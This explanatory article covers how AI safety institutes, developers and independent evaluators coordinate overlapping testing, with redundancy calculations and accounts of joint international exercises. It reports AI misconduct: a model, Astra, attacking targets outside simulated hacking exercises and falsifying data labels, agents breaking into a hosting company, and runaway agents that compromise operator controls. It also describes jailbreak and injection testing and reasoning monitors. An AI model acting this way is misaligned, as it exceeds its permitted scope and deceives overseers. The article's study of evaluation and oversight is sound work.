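# Coordination among overlapping AI safety programmes and competing frontier developers

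## What are the AI safety programmes, and what would coordinating them mean?

An AI safety programme is an organised effort to find out whether an advanced AI system could do serious harm, or to prevent that harm. Governments, companies, charities and small research firms all run such programmes. Most programmes focus on the products of a few *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As a result, the people who run them often do similar work. Since 2023 they have set up several arrangements for working together: a forum of developers, a network of government institutes and, in September 2026, a voluntary accord between six companies and the White House. Coordination here means any such arrangement, whether its members only share information or agree to obey a common authority.

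### The kinds of programme

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, a division of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

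Such institutes mostly depend on developers to give them access, but regulators and law enforcers can compel developers to comply. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the United States, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he believes showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

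The developers have their own programmes, each built around a *company safety framework*, a document that sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for, how much of each crosses a threshold, and what safeguards it will then apply. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves AI) and has two main thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. Anthropic draws a similar line between "CB-1" capabilities, which concern existing weapons, and "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. It treats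 its model Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Both companies write their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them. A company can also run two frameworks at once, as Anthropic did when it assessed its Mythos 5 model under both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework.

Independent evaluators test models from outside government and the company that developed them, though usually with access that the company grants. They include Irregular, a security firm that measures how well models can hack, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Public and philanthropic research funds pay for the science that the other programmes draw on. One example is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI runs with other funders, which makes UK AISI a research funder as well as a government body.

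### One model on its way to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The first checks came during training. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It kept certain larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting. It also required Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether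 a model stays within what its users and developers intend, before its own staff could use them.

The system card names many outside groups that tested Astra's capabilities and behaviour. OpenAI ran its own hacking benchmarks and had its experts supervise Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating system. Irregular then ran three more sets of hacking tests. On one of them, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio worked alongside OpenAI's internal team on biology tests. The two outside testers for alignment were UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems. UK AISI also examined how easily a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. The firm Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, and four private teams tried to talk the model out of its refusals.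 SecureBio also checked whether the safeguards refused harmful biology requests, and they refused 82.9% of those it had marked for refusal.

OpenAI still made the launch decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, drawing on an internal report fuller than the public one, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were good enough for launch.

Reviews continue after a model is released. ITPro reported that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for longer work inside the company. The signatories of the White House accord, including OpenAI, have pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In August, the White House also completed a voluntary federal scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc,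 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not published the scheme by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell which of the tests above it would repeat.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses the word "duplication" in a narrow sense that does not cover all of this. Its handbook for analysts, *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), defines the three terms separately and places them on a continuum, because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication.

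*Fragmentation* exists where more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and there is room to improve the service. The American handling of runaway AI agents fits this definition. In October 2026 the federal centre CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a developer with such an incident should meet any legal duty to report to CISA and should also voluntarily tell the other two, which makes three federal recipients for one event. Fragmented agencies can still work together, as these three did in writing the guidance.

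*Overlap* exists where programmes have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies to reach them, or serve similar beneficiaries. The alignment tests on Astra are a clear case. UK AISI and Apollo both wanted to know whether the model would misbehave without being told to, and both looked for sabotage of research, but they tested it in different situations and found different things. UK AISI found no sabotage of AI safety research. In its simulated hacking exercises, however, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, falling to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

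*Duplication*, strictly defined, occurs when two or more programmes engage in the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. Real examples are harder to find than the general complaint suggests, but the Astra card contains something close to one. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of difficult virology questions devised by SecureBio and reported a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal to answer counts as a success. SecureBio ran the same test on a pre-release version of the model and reported 57.8%, excluding refusals. OpenAI's score would be roughly 60% if it also excluded refusals, within about two points of SecureBio's. Both organisations therefore ran the same test on the same model for the benefit of the same developer. The definition does not address whether the second run was a waste or a useful check on the first, and GAO itself accepts that a large or complex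 task may call for several agencies.

Overlap and duplication are easy to confuse when the only evidence is a list of names. The contents list of the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, has separate entries for cyber tests by Irregular, the American institute and UK AISI. Readers can tell from that list that the three overlapped, but they would need to know that the testers set the same tasks before calling it duplication.

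GAO developed these terms for federal agencies and says that analysts can adapt them to private programmes. It has applied them in yearly reports since 2011. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) estimates that this work has produced about $774 billion in financial benefits, including savings unrelated to duplication.

### Degrees of coordination

Organisations whose work overlaps can respond in several ways, each of which means giving up some independence. The table lists these responses from least to most independence given up.

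| Degree | What the members do | What each one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Tell one another about threats, flaws and results | Sole possession of what it knows, and some control over where the knowledge travels |
| Dividing the work | Take one part each and rely on the others for the rest | Its own view of the parts it leaves to others |
| Testing jointly | Run one test together on an agreed plan | Sole control of the method, the timetable and the wording of the result |
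| Recognising results | Accept another member's test instead of repeating it | The second look, and the chance of catching the other's mistake |
| Adopting common standards | Use the same methods, thresholds or report forms | The freedom to choose its own, stricter or looser |
| Accepting binding decisions | Comply with a ruling even after arguing against it | The last word |

Frontier developers took the first step in March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for leading developers, signed an agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons.

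Under OpenAI's arrangement with its four new evaluators, each does different work. Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). Transluce searches for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models while they are still in training. These tasks overlap little as described, but the division is only as good as the list of tasks, and OpenAI, whose models are being examined, announced that list. If the list omits something, each evaluator could reasonably assume that another is covering it.

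Joint testing goes further and requires testers to agree on many details. The two alignment testers, Apollo and UK AISI, used different baselines when they studied Astra. Apollo had Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. It had no such access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI used GPT-5.6 Sol as its baseline when it studied how far Astra could control its reasoning. A joint test would have needed one version of the model, the same access for both teams and one baseline.

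Under *mutual recognition*, a public authority accepts tests or approvals made under another authority, and the other does the same in return. This requires more trust, because the authority that accepts a result did not see it being made. It also requires good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has agreed on principles that matter partly for this reason. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them: evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it fully enough that others can replicate it, and report how uncertain the result is. The Network's members and the developers they met did not agree on how flexible a template for such reports should be, which is a question about common standards.

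A common standard would make the virology scores easier to compare. OpenAI and SecureBio treated refusals differently, each for a defensible reason, and a reader comparing 63.1% with 57.8% would greatly overestimate their disagreement. A shared rule for handling refusals would remove that confusion, but one organisation would have to give up its preferred method. Shared thresholds would require a larger concession. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to use one definition of a dangerous biological capability, at least one of them might have to add safeguards, or be free to drop some, based on a definition it did not write.

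No frontier developer has accepted the last step through any of the voluntary arrangements described here. The accord's signatories "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House, as quoted by Reuters. Courts and regulators can bind a company, but they do so through law rather than through the company's agreement to coordinate.

The table is ordered by how much independence members lose, which need not match the order in which they act. Recognition often comes after common standards, because few testers will rely on a result produced by a method they would have rejected.

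### What a standing body adds

Members can reach any of these degrees of coordination through a single agreement. They can also create a *standing body*, a permanent organisation with members, rules and usually a secretariat.

An agreement records what its signatories were willing to promise when they signed it. The six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and in early December administration officials had to call them together to discuss how to carry it out and to set dates for some of its promises. A standing body would already have scheduled that meeting, and would have had staff to draft the dates beforehand and to check in February whether everyone had kept them. The Network works partly in this way, so its members did not have to negotiate again over whether to meet. Britain is its coordinator for 2026, and the questions that members left open at their 2025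 meeting in San Diego passed to the next one, at a summit in India, and from there into plans for written guidance.

AI tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI retired several of its own between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra because models had come close to perfect scores. Somebody has to remember why a group chose a test, what the earlier scores meant and when to stop relying on it. A one-off text is poorly suited to this and to settling disputes. If two testers count refusals differently, each can publish a number without resolving the difference. A body with a procedure can put the question to a committee and get one answer, which members can plan around even if they dislike it.

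Making an office permanent does not secure any of this. CAISSI is permanent, but the Associated Press reported that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that its officials now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

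## When does overlap waste effort, and when does it help?

Organisations that coordinate usually remove some of the overlap between their programmes. Whether they should depends on what purpose the overlap served, and GAO's definitions don't settle that question.

### What overlap costs

Much of the extra work falls on whoever is being evaluated. A developer with three evaluators has to arrange access three times and answer three sets of questions, often about the same model in the same week. Environmental lawyers, who deal with hundreds of related treaties, call this kind of duplication "treaty congestion". *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how governments travel to separate meetings and file separate reports, while separate secretariats repeat one another's work. Rich countries can manage this more easily than poor ones, and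 the paper describes the same strain on civil society groups trying to follow AI meetings around the world.

Conflicting demands do more damage than repeated ones. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to cut, and governments took decades to amend the treaty to fix this. The concern about answering to several authorities is older. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts a dispute of the early 1940s in which the political scientist Herman Finer argued that democratic ministerial responsibility depends on clear lines of command.

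Overlap also spreads experts thinly, because few people can test a frontier model well and every new body has to hire from among them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) likewise finds many initiatives and few people to staff them, although it favours a network of institutions over a single point of control.

The last drawback is *forum shopping*, which means taking a matter to whichever body is likely to be most lenient or, as political scientists also use the term, to offer some other advantage. Cihon and his co-authors give the example of intellectual property. Developed countries did not want the UN's trade and development conference to handle it, so they pushed it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. In AI, at least four international bodies write technical standards, and *Global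 AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies can choose among them. Powerful players do this best, but others do it too. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one.

### Why a second checker helps

The classic defence of overlap is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an emergency landing he had lived through. The pilot told him afterwards that he had compensated for a rudder problem with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant, and he applied the point to government. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that in an organisation cut down to the fewest possible parts, "error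 could not be detected". He also advised agencies to try several competing strategies at once and to keep them separate, because a plan in operation is an experiment and experiments need controls.

How separate the backups are matters as much as how many there are. Landau's pilot had other controls that the fault had not affected, whereas a second rudder might have failed for the same reason as the first.

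Suppose that a model has a real hazard and that each of two evaluators misses it with probability *q*. The chance that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two evaluators' misses. At ρ = 0, one evaluator missing the hazard doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and at ρ = 1 they always miss together. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The chance that both miss is q² if their misses are independent and can be at most q, and ρ is the fraction of the way from q² to q.

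If each evaluator misses 30% of hazards (q = 0.3, an illustrative value), adding a second evaluator reduces the share missed to 9% when their misses are independent. When the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, the two together miss 19.5%, and at ρ = 1 they miss 30%, so the second test adds nothing. For any q and ρ, the improvement is q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so the value of a second test falls linearly as the correlation grows.

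A less accurate second evaluator can therefore be more useful than a better one if its misses are independent of the first evaluator's. If the second evaluator missed half of all hazards, independently of the first, both would miss 15% of hazards, compared with 19.5% if the second were as good as the first but tended to miss the same ones.

Harmonising methods can remove the benefit of a second test. If two institutes adopt the same questions, prompting method and threshold, both will miss any hazard that the shared method cannot reveal. Suppose that agreeing on best practice cuts each institute's miss rate from 30% to 20% but makes their misses identical. Together they now miss 20% of hazards, more than double the 9% they would have missed with worse but independent methods. If their misses had already correlated at 0.5, their combined miss rate would barely change.

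Some harmonising is harmless, such as a shared rule for counting refusals, which doesn't change what anyone asks the model. Repeating an identical test, as OpenAI and SecureBio did with the virology questions, can catch mistakes in running it, such as a wrongly configured model, but not gaps in the questions. Apollo and UK AISI used different setups and caught different misbehaviour in Astra. If they had agreed on one setup, as institutes must when they test jointly, they might well have missed one of those findings.

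All this assumes that a warning from either evaluator stops the release. Under forum shopping, a developer can go to both evaluators and needs a pass from only one, so the hazard gets through if at least one of them misses it. The probability of that is 2q − P(both miss).

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Hazard gets through if both must pass the model | Hazard gets through if one pass is enough |
|---|---|---|
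| 0 | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

When a developer needs only one pass, independence between evaluators makes things worse, because the developer is more likely to satisfy one of two quite different evaluators than one of two similar ones. Mutual recognition carries the same risk if a company may apply to several authorities and use whichever approval it gets. Requiring both passes causes more false alarms. If two independent evaluators each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, together they would hold up nearly 10%.

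An evaluator who knows that someone else is also checking may check less carefully. Ting (2003) pointed out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. He instead modelled agencies that choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the politicians who oversee them. If two independent evaluators relax until each misses 55% of hazards, together they miss about 30%. This is no better than one evaluator who misses 30% when working alone, even though the public has paid for two.

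### Keeping in touch

Overlapping bodies also need ways to share their findings. Ten bodies would need 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to deal with each other directly, and each link would have its own contacts and confidentiality terms. They would need only ten links if they all dealt with one hub. An eleventh member would add ten links to the direct arrangement and one to the hub. The Network has ten members, so the comparison is realistic, although not every pair would need a close relationship.

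A hub reduces the communication needed between members. If members also take their test methods from it, they will tend to miss the same problems, and a mistake at the hub will reach all of them. They can avoid most of this by using the hub to share results, report forms and information about threats, while still designing their own tests.

### Regime complexes

Scholars of international relations have studied the same trade-off at the level of whole institutions. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) coined the usual term, *regime complex*, for a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one issue. The paper examined who owns plant genes. States had written rules on this in at least five places, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological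 Diversity, and no agreement automatically overrode another.

Raustiala and Victor expected existing rules in such an arrangement to limit what negotiators can write next. They also expected governments to look for the forum that suits them, and contradictions to build up at the "joints" between institutions. Finally, they expected diplomats to write broad rules and leave officials to sort out the contradictions in practice, because nobody can renegotiate everything at once.

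Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, were more hopeful. They argued that a loose set of institutions can have advantages over any single regime that governments would accept, because members can make different commitments on different issues and change course as they learn. Their 2010 draft calls the alternative an institutional monopoly. The Kyoto Protocol had one main scheme for crediting emission cuts in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts, yet governments found the scheme very hard to fix and had no rival scheme to turn to.

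The two authors warned that a badly connected arrangement can produce gridlock or a race to the bottom. They listed six standards for judging loose arrangements: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clear rules, durability and consistency with scientific knowledge. They also saw little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough to meet widely discussed goals. That concern about speed is important for AI safety because the technology changes within months.

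AI now has its own regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Geith and others coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them and only weak differences in what they do.

### One central AI body or several?

The best argument for a central body is that it could settle conflicts. The WTO has enough authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Cihon and colleagues blame turf wars and contradictory policies on the UN Environment Programme's lack of such authority. An AI body as strong as the WTO could leave companies without a more lenient forum to turn to. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one proposal for giving an AI body that strength. An International AI Organisation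 would certify that states meet international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

The best argument against a central body is that it may be wrong, with no other body alongside it. Cihon and his co-authors point out that lobbyists would have a single target, that failure would affect every issue in the body's remit at once, and that a weak institution which survives can block a better one. A central body might also arrive late. Nineteen countries negotiated a round of tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, whereas the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A central body also can't easily combine strict rules with wide membership, since strict rules keep important countries away. However, having many forums doesn't reliably prevent capture, because the richest players can afford to send people to all of them.

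The three researchers thought a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending on how well it was designed. They recommended watching the existing institutions in the meantime.

Four years later, Roberts and colleagues argued for strengthening existing institutions. They reject the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency because nuclear inspectors can monitor a physical bottleneck in materials, and governments agreed that nuclear weapons threatened their existence. Even so, the agency, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They prefer aligning targets, sharing information and creating ways to resolve conflicts, with the OECD supplying expert guidance for now. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that partial arrangements between willing parties are better than a perfect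 arrangement that comes later, because they can start soon and their members can learn from them.

Others doubt that loose cooperation will achieve much. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls the hopeful reading of AI's regime complex "glass-half full", at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest. There may also be more than one central body. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, open to any sovereign state and focused on development. Guey and his co-authors read it as a dissatisfied state's attempt to contest existing rules by building a new institution, though when they wrote, in June 2026, it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. Two rival bodies could have the rigidity of central institutions and still let countries choose whichever suited them.

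The case for having several bodies is much stronger for testing than for rule-making, though much of this debate treats the two together. Two different tests of the same model can both be informative, but a developer cannot comply with two regulators whose orders contradict each other.

### Telling useful overlap from waste

The earlier formula gives a rough rule for deciding whether to test the same model a second time. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is present and *L* the harm avoided by catching it. The second test is worth about p × L × q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), and it is worth running if that exceeds its cost, including the developer's time and whatever else the experts could have been doing. If a hazard that would do $1 billion of damage has a 1% chance of being present, and q is still 0.3, the second test is worth about $1 million at ρ = 0.5 but $210,000 at ρ = 0.9. A test costing $500,000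 would be worth running only in the first case. Evaluators could estimate ρ by giving both teams models with planted flaws and counting how often both miss the same flaw.

The rule holds only if the institutions around the tests are in order, which comes down to three questions:

1. Does a warning from either body have consequences?
2. Can the developer choose its examiner, or ignore one after satisfying another?
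3. Can the developer comply with both bodies at once?

Cihon and his co-authors suggest tracking whether the bodies across a whole field contradict one another, whether they take steps to complement one another, and whether anyone is filling the gaps.

By this test, repeating the virology run on Astra was worthwhile if it took little effort, but a new set of biology questions would probably have added more. Under the American guidance, developers report the same incident to three federal agencies. The agencies may notice different things in a report, but the developer gains nothing by writing it three times, so a single form sent to all three would keep the useful part of the overlap.

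## How do governments coordinate their AI safety institutes?

Governments coordinate their testing across borders mainly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain set up its AI safety institute in November 2023, and several other governments soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Network grew out of that statement and first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024.

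The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are represented only through the European Union. Kenya joined the Network without having signed the statement.

The Network writes its published guidance by consensus, with members printing the points they agree on and listing the rest as open questions. Members also use their own staff for the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on one joint exercise, lists 46 contributors from the countries that took part. Australia's contributors included researchers from Data61, part of its national research agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources'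 *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The Network only issues guidance. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and it cannot force a member to adopt a method. Even UK AISI, the best-funded government institute of its kind, has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

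### Different jobs under similar names

The members' offices have different purposes. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, studies what advanced AI can do, develops ways to reduce the risks and tries to shape policy worldwide. When the Trump administration replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI in June 2025, it gave the new centre a narrower job. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, CAISI would evaluate American and "adversary" systems, look for national security risks and track international competition. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, so it may need evidence that it can defend in a dispute with a company.

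An office's purpose affects what it can do with a shared result. A research body generally wants to publish, while a security body may want to keep the same finding secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes both the British and American institutes as turning towards national security. That could make it easier for the two to work together, but also make them more careful about what they tell the other eight members.

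Their budgets differ too. In October 2026 Britain promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than ten times the American centre's annual budget.

### Testing the same models

Members ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025 to learn how to test together. Each time, they said that the scores mattered less than the method.

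The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, so the institutes did not need special access. They gave it school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions, to see whether it would invent answers. The American team also tested it in fourteen languages and found it much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

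| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading (F1, which combines precision and recall) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning, and their software extracted its final answers differently. After they shared code and logs and aligned these details, the largest gap between their scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6. Singapore might never have questioned its score of 89.9% if the other two teams had not run the same test.

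The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. The first approach measures the model's best performance and the second measures its performance with little help, and both are reasonable things to measure. The teams suggested reporting the range of scores across approaches, and discussed registering methods before testing.

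In February 2025 the Network presented a larger exercise in Paris, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. One half of the exercise tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, hold in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and *jailbreaking* (using prompts to get around a model's safety rules). Members produced more than 6,000 new translations of these prompts.

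Singapore ran the tests in every language. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A third model graded the answers, and people from each participating institute checked its grades. Vij and colleagues report that safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English level and were weakest against jailbreaking.

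Human reviewers found errors in the automated grades, especially in Telugu and Farsi, although the grades had looked fairly consistent across languages. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other, even within one language. Politeness was another difficulty, because the models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi.

Britain led the other half, which covered hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes 800 attempts at tasks from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and 130,000 runs of prompts from a French test. This time members agreed on the prompts in advance and all used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. They found that this made the results faster to review, but did not say by how much.

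Members turned to testing AI agents in the exercise published at their Vancouver meeting in July 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. The American institute had helped lead the pilot and had contributed analysis to the hacking tests presented in Paris.

Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The tests added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. One agent passed about 57% of tasks in its best language and the other about 35%, compared with top scores of around 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The institutes warned that the models and tasks had changed too much for a strict comparison. The two models used as graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too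 lenient.

UK AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also reports. The three offices started from the same settings, then each varied different ones. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their ability.

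The temperature result complicates the case for common standards. If two institutes test two models with identical settings, their procedure is consistent, but the settings may bring out the best performance in only one of the models.

### The new name

At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network's members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on science that can keep up with the technology. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a move from a narrower concern with safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable measurement.

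The change also looks like a retreat, because the United States had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American centre, also removed the word from the name of an industry consortium that had grown to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Trump administration may have found it easier to stay in a Network without "safety" in its name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* suggests that the United States was still taking part in 2026.

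The Network's work changed less than one would expect from its new name. The three pilot teams had already said in 2024 that they were studying methods, not trying to produce findings about safety. But the Network's stated purpose did shift. The British announcement linked measurement to public trust and AI adoption, and the Network's later guidance has the same emphasis. The view that the renaming was a retreat is partly right, although the Network had no power to act on a dangerous result under either name.

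### What members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions. UK AISI lists clear aims, repeatable methods and statements of uncertainty. It also says evaluators should check their results for faults even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts. They should report each evaluation separately and explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in use, which the pilot teams had disagreed about.

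Members left open whether every test needs a *risk model*, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They also hadn't settled what to test first, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how three institutes each addressed one question. France's institute proposed working out which decision a result would inform, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests found something. Canada's institute favoured openness, except about material such as weapons-related datasets and effective jailbreaks. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

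The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document separates how evaluators obtain answers from how they score them. Scoring should always be the same across the models being compared. Evaluators may vary prompts and settings to find each model's best performance, provided they record the changes. Members also recommend checking a sample of automated grades against human judgement, which fits what they had seen in Paris and Vancouver.

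This is a sensible place to draw the line, because it makes scores comparable while leaving evaluators free to look for what others miss.

The document covers only a small part of pre-release testing, however. It is meant for outside evaluators who use existing question sets. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI and Apollo found Astra's misbehaviour through kinds of test that the document excludes. Members plan to work on agents next.

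### Britain, America and access to unreleased models

The closest cooperation on unreleased models has been between the British and American institutes. In late 2024 they evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They ran separate but complementary tests and published a joint report on each model. This divided some of the work while still providing two assessments of each model, but it was possible only because each developer had given both institutes access.

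Each institute arranges its own access to developers' models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements also allow testing after release and related research. UK AISI relies on separate voluntary arrangements. If a developer gives only one institute access, the other cannot repeat a test or check a surprising result, even if its partner is willing to discuss it.

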